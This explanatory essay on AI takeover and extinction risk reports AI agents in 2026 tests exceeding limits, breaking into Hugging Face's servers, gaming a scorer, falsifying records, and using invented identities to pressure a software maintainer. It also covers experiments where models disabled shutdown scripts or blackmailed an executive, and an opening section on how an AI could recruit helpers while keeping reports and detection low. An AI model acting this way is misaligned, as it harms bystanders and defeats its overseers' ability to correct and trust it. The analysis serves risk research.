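Fraud gives some idea of what strangers can persuade people to do without AI. The US Federal Trade Commission received about 64,000 reports of romance scams in 2023, with losses of more than $1 billion. Many victims send money to someone they have never met, a far greater sacrifice than giving away a £1 bonus. Most also misunderstand what they are helping with, as people helping an AI might.

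The number of helpers matters less than who they are. If a plan needed a skill that one person in 10,000 has, a random group of 1,200 would probably not include anyone who had it. An AI would have to look for people with that skill, or use less specialised helpers to earn the money to hire them.

### The risk of exposure

Both the people who help an AI and those who refuse can expose it. If a fraction h of the people it approaches agree to help and a fraction r report the approach, the AI should expect r/h reports per helper. If one person in a million helps and one in 10,000 reports it, that is 100 reports per helper. Approaching all 1.2 billion users would produce 1,200 helpers and about 120,000 reports, which would be very hard to overlook.

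An AI could improve this ratio by choosing its targets. In a group where one person in a hundred would help, it would need to approach only 120,000 people to get the same 1,200 helpers, and at the same reporting rate it should expect 12 reports. Disguising the request as an ordinary job would also lower the reporting rate.

Developers could detect a chatbot that was recruiting its own users without waiting for complaints, because the conversations would run on company servers, where automated checks could search them for a pattern that no single user would notice. An escaped copy could avoid those checks, but it would lose access to those users.

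In *Just the Facts*, an AI's arguments still worked after it had disclosed its purpose, so warning the public about a dangerous AI would help less than hoped if people kept talking to it. But the AI in that experiment was correcting false beliefs, and a warning that an AI was dangerous would give people a much better reason to end the conversation.

The safest course for an AI would therefore be to approach a few well-chosen people. The experiments on personalisation are a poor guide to how well it could choose them, because they tested only whether an AI gains much by adapting its arguments to each person.

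## Observed behaviour: unauthorised actions and automated AI research

In the summer of 2026, AI systems under test took actions on the open internet that nobody had asked for, against people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. The tests measured hacking skill, but their results are some of the best evidence so far on whether an AI's goals can conflict with what people want. The evidence on whether AI could soon improve itself very quickly comes mostly from AI companies' own records.

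### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one specified weakness. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it believed the agents could not reach the internet.

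The agents reached it anyway. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them together with flaws in the company's software to get further in. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent.

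OpenAI let two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of deaths after an AI takeover appeared above, spend six days at the company examining what had happened. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active there when the attack began quickly took part.

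The incident is also evidence about whether people would correct a dangerous system in time. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert from a security tool found agents using a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic crashed an internal service, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. It didn't notice the activity connected with Hugging Face until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

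People saw several warning signs but didn't realise how serious they were, which is one of the ways correction fails in the extinction argument. But the agents were far from the tireless pursuer that the reach argument describes. Early on 12 July a large fraction of them stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators, and the attack largely petered out. METR doesn't know why they stopped, though it suspects an outside process.

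### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, and many of the agents on the message board had been given one of these by accident. Within hours they worked out how to generate correct answers without solving the exercises. They then convinced themselves that an automated scorer would check how they had got them, and spent days looking for ways to fool it. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because its files might reveal how the scorer worked.

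OpenAI had no such check. A company suffered a serious break-in because of a misunderstanding about a test, on which the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

METR used an AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
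| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of these is a wish to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. METR's later evidence shows that many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This evidence contradicts Fortune's suggestion that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

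A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. When a third proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a fourth vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the email was never sent. But METR found that such concerns very rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the records found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

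Some agents also sacrificed their own chances of success to help the others, for example by running experiments that would almost certainly make them fail. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the argument that AI systems will tend to preserve themselves, because many of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did, so they had little to gain by continuing. One reasoned that sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

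The evidence on deception is mixed. In at least 96 of the records, agents had falsified some entries about their own actions. These were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to trick the scorer, not people. METR found only rare, weak signs that agents intended to deceive humans. The clearest were misleading descriptions on malicious code sent to Hugging Face.

There are good reasons to treat these findings with caution. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and that model had taken part in the attack. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it. OpenAI also chose the period that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the report identifies every removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something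 much worse in other circumstances, which is the most relevant question for extinction risk.

### False identities and a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later that month, but it involved far more deception of real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the models internet access and, as in OpenAI's tests, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

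| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent files and messages to other people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run its code.

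The rate of nine runs in 43, about one in five, would be a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves like this. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, because that agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone or forbidden it from doing so. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without going outside it. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went outside the challenge in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or whether it sometimes thought the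 whole internet was part of the exercise.

The attempt to manipulate the maintainer is closer to what an unfriendly AI would need to do than anything in the persuasion experiments. The maintainer had not volunteered for a study, had a reason to be suspicious, and was being asked for something that mattered. The attempt failed, but one failure is little evidence of how often such attempts would work, and AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases because human vigilance was the only safeguard.

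AISI ran a follow-up test with simulated targets and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, made unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only one comparison in one setting, but it counts against the hope that this behaviour disappears as models improve.

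### Shutdown and harm in simulated settings

Researchers have also built artificial situations to see whether a model would resist being switched off or let someone die.

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in 7 of 100.

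Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted because the instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or permitting the shutdown took priority. When they changed the wording to give the shutdown priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. This is strong evidence against interpreting the original result as a will to live. Palisade later reported that some other models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to, so ambiguity may not explain every case.

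Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from several companies by giving them the job of handling email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and a majority of the models were willing to cancel the alert that would bring help.

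The obvious objection is that the researchers designed the test to produce this result. They gave the model a motive, showed it the compromising information and removed the gentler options. In practice, executives are rarely trapped in a room where an AI controls the alarm. Even Soares told Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that the cases of AIs avoiding shutdown came from "somewhat contrived lab conditions".

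A model might also treat such a story as fiction and play the part it seems to call for. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If it had merely been playing along, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it described as tests. However, what a model writes about its beliefs doesn't always reflect them.

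The study therefore shows that some models would choose a person's death over the loss of their goal in a story designed to force that choice. It can't show how often such choices would come up outside the story. The two incidents of July 2026, by contrast, happened on the real internet without anyone planning them, but no one's life was at stake.

### How well this fits the case for extinction

The July incidents closely match one part of the argument from indifference, the pursuit of a goal past the limits people have set. OpenAI described its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents were good at finding ways to reach their goals, knew they were breaking the rules, and mostly carried on. It is no longer reasonable to dismiss the whole argument as a confusion picked up from films.

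It is much harder to infer from this behaviour that an AI would have goals that conflict with human survival. Nobody has shown that any of these agents had the goal of killing people, or a plan that people's deaths would help. The agents were trying to pass a test, a goal that leaves a system very little to do once the test is over. If future systems have only goals of this kind, they could cause a great deal of damage without ever having a reason to take over the world, let alone to look for survivors.

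However, some of the agents' actions served more than their own tests. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor with more time left, and others worked on tools that could only help agents still running after they themselves had finished. A system whose goal was high scores in general, not just on its current test, would have a reason to take control of whatever awards the scores and keep people from taking it back. I think the most important question these incidents leave open is whether training produces goals limited to the current test or general ones.

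Some of the people who know the evidence best are more alarmed than this. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots to do what people want, devoted part of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November to the attack. According to the summary in Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except mainly that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

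Those are large omissions, because they account for most of the difference between cheating and taking over. Christiano expects them to be temporary because present training methods reward high scores, and punishing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. He had been more measured about the harm so far. In October, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* quoted him as saying that the incidents had caused "very small-scale harms", but that much more powerful systems might do something irreversible.

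### How much AI research AI already does

The danger from any of these tendencies depends partly on how fast AI becomes more capable, and therefore on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. The figure comes from Anthropic's own index, which uses ratings by its own models, so outsiders can't easily tell how generous the ratings were. The company also reported that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration.

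The two results are compatible. Suppose that the 26 per cent suddenly took no time at all while everything else went on at the old speed. The whole would then take 74 per cent as long as before, which makes it

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. On these assumptions, doubling the speed would require AI to remove half of the work. "Leading" a piece of research isn't the same as finishing it instantly, so the real gain could be smaller. It could also be larger if AI lets the company attempt far more projects than it otherwise would.

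*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models self-improvement as a network of feedback loops. The effect of going once around a loop is the product of its elasticities. Each elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent.

A simplified example with a single loop shows why the product of the two elasticities matters. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in AI makes researchers 0.5 per cent more productive, and that a 1 per cent rise in their productivity improves AI by 1.2 per cent. The product is 0.6. An initial improvement of 10 per cent then leads to another 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent, and so on, adding up to about 25 per cent, which is a useful boost but not an explosion. If the first elasticity were 0.9 instead, the product would be 1.08 and each round of improvement would be larger than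 the last.

In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues put existing data into their own, richer model and found that the loops are not currently strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seem to be getting stronger. This is consistent with Anthropic's failure to find a sustained doubling, but, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reaction, modest gains now are little reassurance about the future.

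The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a small example of AI doing research. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models and in six days produced an account that people could not have written that quickly by reading the records themselves. Judgement and checking remained bottlenecks, however. The AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another, and METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their mistakes.

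### Christiano's case for faster progress

In his second lecture, on 10 November, Christiano argued that the loops may close soon. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks AI made more progress in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on scarce computing power, but companies are also putting much more money into automating it.

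The comparison is suggestive, but mathematics is close to the best case for AI because a proof can be checked without running an experiment. A new training method may need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works. Christiano also cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports him saying that AI systems did fewer than 2 per cent of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and now do about 40 per cent. The test doesn't measure how much of this large improvement was due to AI itself, and a claim about self-improvement depends on that.

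In September, Christiano put the chance of sustained acceleration at 50 per cent. By November he had raised it to about two-thirds, though he described the data behind the new estimate as low-confidence. He added that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a similar conclusion, but couldn't publish the results, which would mean that outsiders can't check the most relevant evidence.

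| Claim | Source | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research | Anthropic, about itself | Very little |
| No sustained twofold acceleration | Anthropic, about itself | Very little |
| Feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining | Cunningham and colleagues | The model and its assumptions |
| A two-thirds chance of sustained acceleration | Christiano's judgement | His stated reasons |
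| METR staff reached a similar conclusion | Christiano's account | Nothing so far |

Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate Claude's role to impress customers and investors, but also to play it down, which might help it avoid regulation. Its admission that it hadn't found a doubling is somewhat more credible because it makes the 26 per cent figure less impressive.

Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, but he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. He began them by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the lecture text that Wiblin reproduces, even a president who tried to stop the AI systems after such a takeover would be as ineffective as a private citizen fighting the US military. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they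 could. He expects that they won't, which makes the chance lower, but still exceptionally high with realistic policies. He stressed that these numbers don't come from a model and that anybody's figure is a subjective opinion. In September, according to Infobae, he had estimated a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15 per cent chance within three.

He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. This is a stronger claim than it may sound. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada. If p is the chance that AI kills a member of the audience, and cancer would account for a quarter of the remaining cases, AI is the likelier cause only if

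p > 0.25 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 20 per cent. Even so, it is not a prediction of extinction. Christiano said it was reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the planet became hard to live on, and he thought a takeover would be terrible even if people survived it.

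## Surveys and forecasts of extinction from AI

Christiano's probabilities are one person's judgement. Researchers have also collected estimates from groups. The median chance of disaster was below half a per cent in one group and 25 per cent in another, partly because the two groups answered different questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most elaborate attempt from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and published the results in 2023. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead, mostly in politics and economics. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general, and about 30 counted as experts on AI.

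Participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams, read one another's reasoning and revised their numbers. Nobody could be rewarded after human extinction for having predicted it, so for distant events the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. It also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during the debate, even among the most active. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes one of the superforecasters, Peter McCluskey, who thought the organisers should have concentrated on a few questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, instead of spreading the debate over 59. Many of his fellow superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype,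 and he couldn't get them to look at it closely enough to see why he disagreed.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the median AI expert saw a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance at about 2 per cent. For extinction, which the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the medians were 3 per cent for the experts and 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters.

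The individual forecasts behind these medians varied widely. Even without the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of answers from superforecasters and AI experts ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

Doubts about whether AGI would arrive explain only part of the superforecasters' low forecasts. Among those who also answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.225 per cent. When they were asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, their median rose to only 1 per cent. Among the experts who answered the survey, the median rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

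The experts were not a random sample of their professions. According to comments on the institute's announcement, about half of them dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Forty-two per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has long treated AI as a threat to humanity. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning in his part of the tournament.

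### From catastrophe to extinction

The institute asked about catastrophe and extinction separately, so dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast roughly shows how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. The table compares AI with engineered pathogens and nuclear war. The pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the nuclear figures from the institute's post on nuclear risk.

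| Threat | Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear war | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |

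The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone.

Anyone who accepts the reach argument should expect an AI catastrophe to end in extinction more often than a catastrophe that can't pursue survivors. The superforecasters did expect this, with a ratio for AI about ten times their ratio for nuclear war and fourteen times their ratio for engineered pathogens. The experts' ratio for AI is well above their ratio for nuclear war but below the one for pathogens. The experts' pathogen ratio is uncertain, though, because only seven biology experts answered, in a separate survey without any discussion. All the ratios are approximate, since the person with the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

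Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that AI got the highest extinction figure "maybe because it can deliberately hunt down survivors". But the figures reflect only what people believed in 2022, and none of those people had seen an AI search for survivors. People who believed for bad reasons that AI could reach everyone would have given the same figures.

The belief may also have come from some forecasters' expectation that AI, like an asteroid, could ruin living conditions everywhere at once. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions at 0.05 per cent and the chance of extinction at 0.0043 per cent, a ratio of about 9 per cent. That is more than four times their ratio for nuclear war, even though natural disasters do not deliberately target people.

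The ratio for AI also rises with time. Among superforecasters it is 1 per cent for the period to 2030, 4 per cent to 2050 and 18 per cent to 2100. Among AI experts it is 6, 22 and 25 per cent for the same periods. The forecasts for 2030 are so small that their ratio means little, but the trend fits the view that killing everyone would take a much more capable AI than killing a tenth of humanity.

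Even in their forecasts for 2100, both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Alexander offers three possible explanations. People might fight an AI and win. An AI with no aims of its own might help terrorists cause a disaster and then make no attempt to kill the survivors. Or an AI might defeat humanity and let people live.

### Killing all but 5,000 people

The forecasters' most common argument against extinction was that killing nearly everyone would be too difficult in practice. One team wrote that "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult", because tracking so many people down would take vast resources. Another team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes.

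Several teams added that an AI would have no reason to make the effort to kill everyone. One compared remote villagers to raccoons, which an AI would not exterminate because they pose almost no threat to it. This comparison is less reassuring than the team intended because, although raccoons have adapted well to cities, humans have wiped out many other species without seeing them as a threat, usually by hunting them or taking over their habitat.

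The practical argument is stronger. The 250 million people beyond 3G coverage are a far larger obstacle than the two million in the Sahara that the forecasters cited. But one version of the argument fails under the tournament's definition of extinction. A team argued that even the worst possible biological weapons would not end humanity if one uncontacted tribe cut itself off completely. A tribe of a few hundred people would fall below the 5,000 threshold, so the institute would have counted this as extinction. The tribe might also be too small to last.

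Forecasters with higher estimates answered that an AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of yet. They also said people might die as a side effect if an AI removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cooled the planet because computers work better in the cold. Either would kill people in the Sahara without the AI having to find them.

Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments lists hunting for survivors only as a reason to doubt extinction. This weakens Alexander's explanation of the high ratio. Some forecasters may have had the reach argument in mind without writing it down, but their written arguments better fit extinction as a planet-wide side effect.

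### Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment

AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. According to its *FAQ*, it ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI conferences or journals, so it was far more representative of the field than the tournament.

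AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of them answered 5 per cent or more. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a chance above 10 per cent, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question.

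This often appears in headlines as a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, but a researcher who expected people to survive under machines' permanent control could have given the same answer.

A smaller survey from February 2026 has the same problem, because its question doesn't mention AI and so the answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. It asked 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent, with individual answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent.

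Some respondents explained their answers. One put extinction itself below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. Another thought "full extinction is fairly hard" and expected it mainly from indirect effects such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. A third thought extinction was quite likely if people gave up control. The 25 per cent therefore combines several different predictions. Most of the respondents had also chosen their careers because they already thought these risks were serious.

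| Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 59 AI safety and existential risk leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

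The medians rise as the outcome gets broader, but the respondents also differ between rows, so the table can't show how much of the increase comes from the wording.

Scientific American's article objects that framing questions in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. Any survey about extinction has to mention it, but the answer format can greatly change the results. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public, and found that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. One commenter suspected that percentages push people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another pointed out that the examples shown with the odds might also have affected the answers.

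An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, because the experts had already formed considered views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a hundredth of it would matter more than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

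### What individual estimates cover

Well-known researchers often give a single number for their "p(doom)", and listeners tend to assume that doom means extinction. Christiano published a list of probabilities in 2023 to show how much his answer depended on the question.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
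| Most people die, for any reason, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Any of the four figures could be taken as his p(doom), but none is a probability of extinction, because by "most people" he meant more than half. He warned that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent the next, and that readers should treat the figures as having half a significant digit.

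Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he saw about a 35 per cent chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agreed with his colleague Greenblatt about what would follow. Using Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover, this comes to

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

Someone who thinks there is a one in three chance that humanity will lose control of the world to machines may put the chance of extinction at about one in eleven.

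In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the following century at 10 per cent, though some people could survive such a catastrophe. Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, and was dismayed that his estimate was so far above those of both groups in the tournament. After thinking it over, he lowered it to between 20 and 25 per cent, still several times the experts' median. He joked that he was only following the example of the superforecasters and experts, who had also refused to defer to each other.

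### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

The estimates so far come from asking people what they think. Another method starts from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accident record of similar drivers. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tries this for superhuman AI. Since nothing quite like it has existed, the paper uses six imperfect comparisons and averages the figures within each.

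| Comparison | Extinction or equivalent failure | Control of resources or transformation |
|---|---|---|
| A newly dominant species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other proposed threats to humanity | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – |

The comparison with species is the most alarming. Its figures, which include the share of large animals that died out soon after humans reached their part of the world, go as high as 67 per cent. The average is much lower because Freitas-Groff also allowed for the possibility that humans are an exception among species.

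Earlier inventions show how much depends on choices that look technical. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero, but a zero so far doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical correction, which after n harmless inventions estimates the risk from the next one as

0.5 / (n + 1)

With 81 threatening inventions, this gives 0.6 per cent, which matches his lowest figure. Grouping the inventions into seven broad categories instead gives about 6 per cent, close to his highest. The historical record is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how the inventions are counted.

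He combined the comparisons in different ways and got an average chance of extinction by 2070 of between 0.03 and 4 per cent. For AI control of the resources people now have, the average was between 16 and 26 per cent. He considered this gap a distinctive result of the exercise. It supports the distinction between takeover and extinction, but the extinction figure is a probability, while the control figure is mostly an expected share of resources. An AI could manage a fifth of the economy without a takeover.

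Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and parts of it are. For example, his average for existing AI systems' share of the economy is 30.5 per cent, which is lower than the smallest value he gives for that comparison, 34.3 per cent.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They say a trustworthy probability needs either a reference class of similar past events or a model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using the craters left by past impacts, and can calculate the orbits of known asteroids. Human extinction has no past cases, and nobody has a theory of AI from which to calculate its probability. The figures therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why a government should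 defer to it.

They also doubt that a good forecasting record shows someone can judge very rare events, because superforecasters earned their records on events that happen fairly often. Someone could be excellent at predicting elections and still overestimate the chance of one-in-a-million disasters by a factor of 10,000, and no ordinary test would reveal the error.

Waiting won't settle the matter either. Suppose that humanity reaches 2100 without AI having killed everyone. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 99.62 per cent and the AI experts 97 per cent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of

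0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

An observer who had started out with no idea which group was right would end up 50.7 per cent confident in the superforecasters.

Freitas-Groff anticipated part of this criticism, which forecasters call "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. He replied that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. This is a good defence of using reference classes in argument, but a weak one of the resulting probabilities, since his own priors for extinction run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, more than a thousandfold difference.

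The Forecasting Research Institute has responded by looking for evidence that will arrive sooner. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. These questions cover subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them overall. If one group had done much better, that would have been some reason to trust its view of extinction.

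Reciprocal scoring favours the lower estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24 per cent. The organisers also found that people very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. But the top group of experts had only five members. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps only because they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years.

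For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. They produced 75 about nearer-term events whose answers ought to change people's estimates of the risk. This partly answers the objection, because someone who says in advance what would change their mind is doing more than reporting a feeling, but it doesn't show that their original estimate was accurate.

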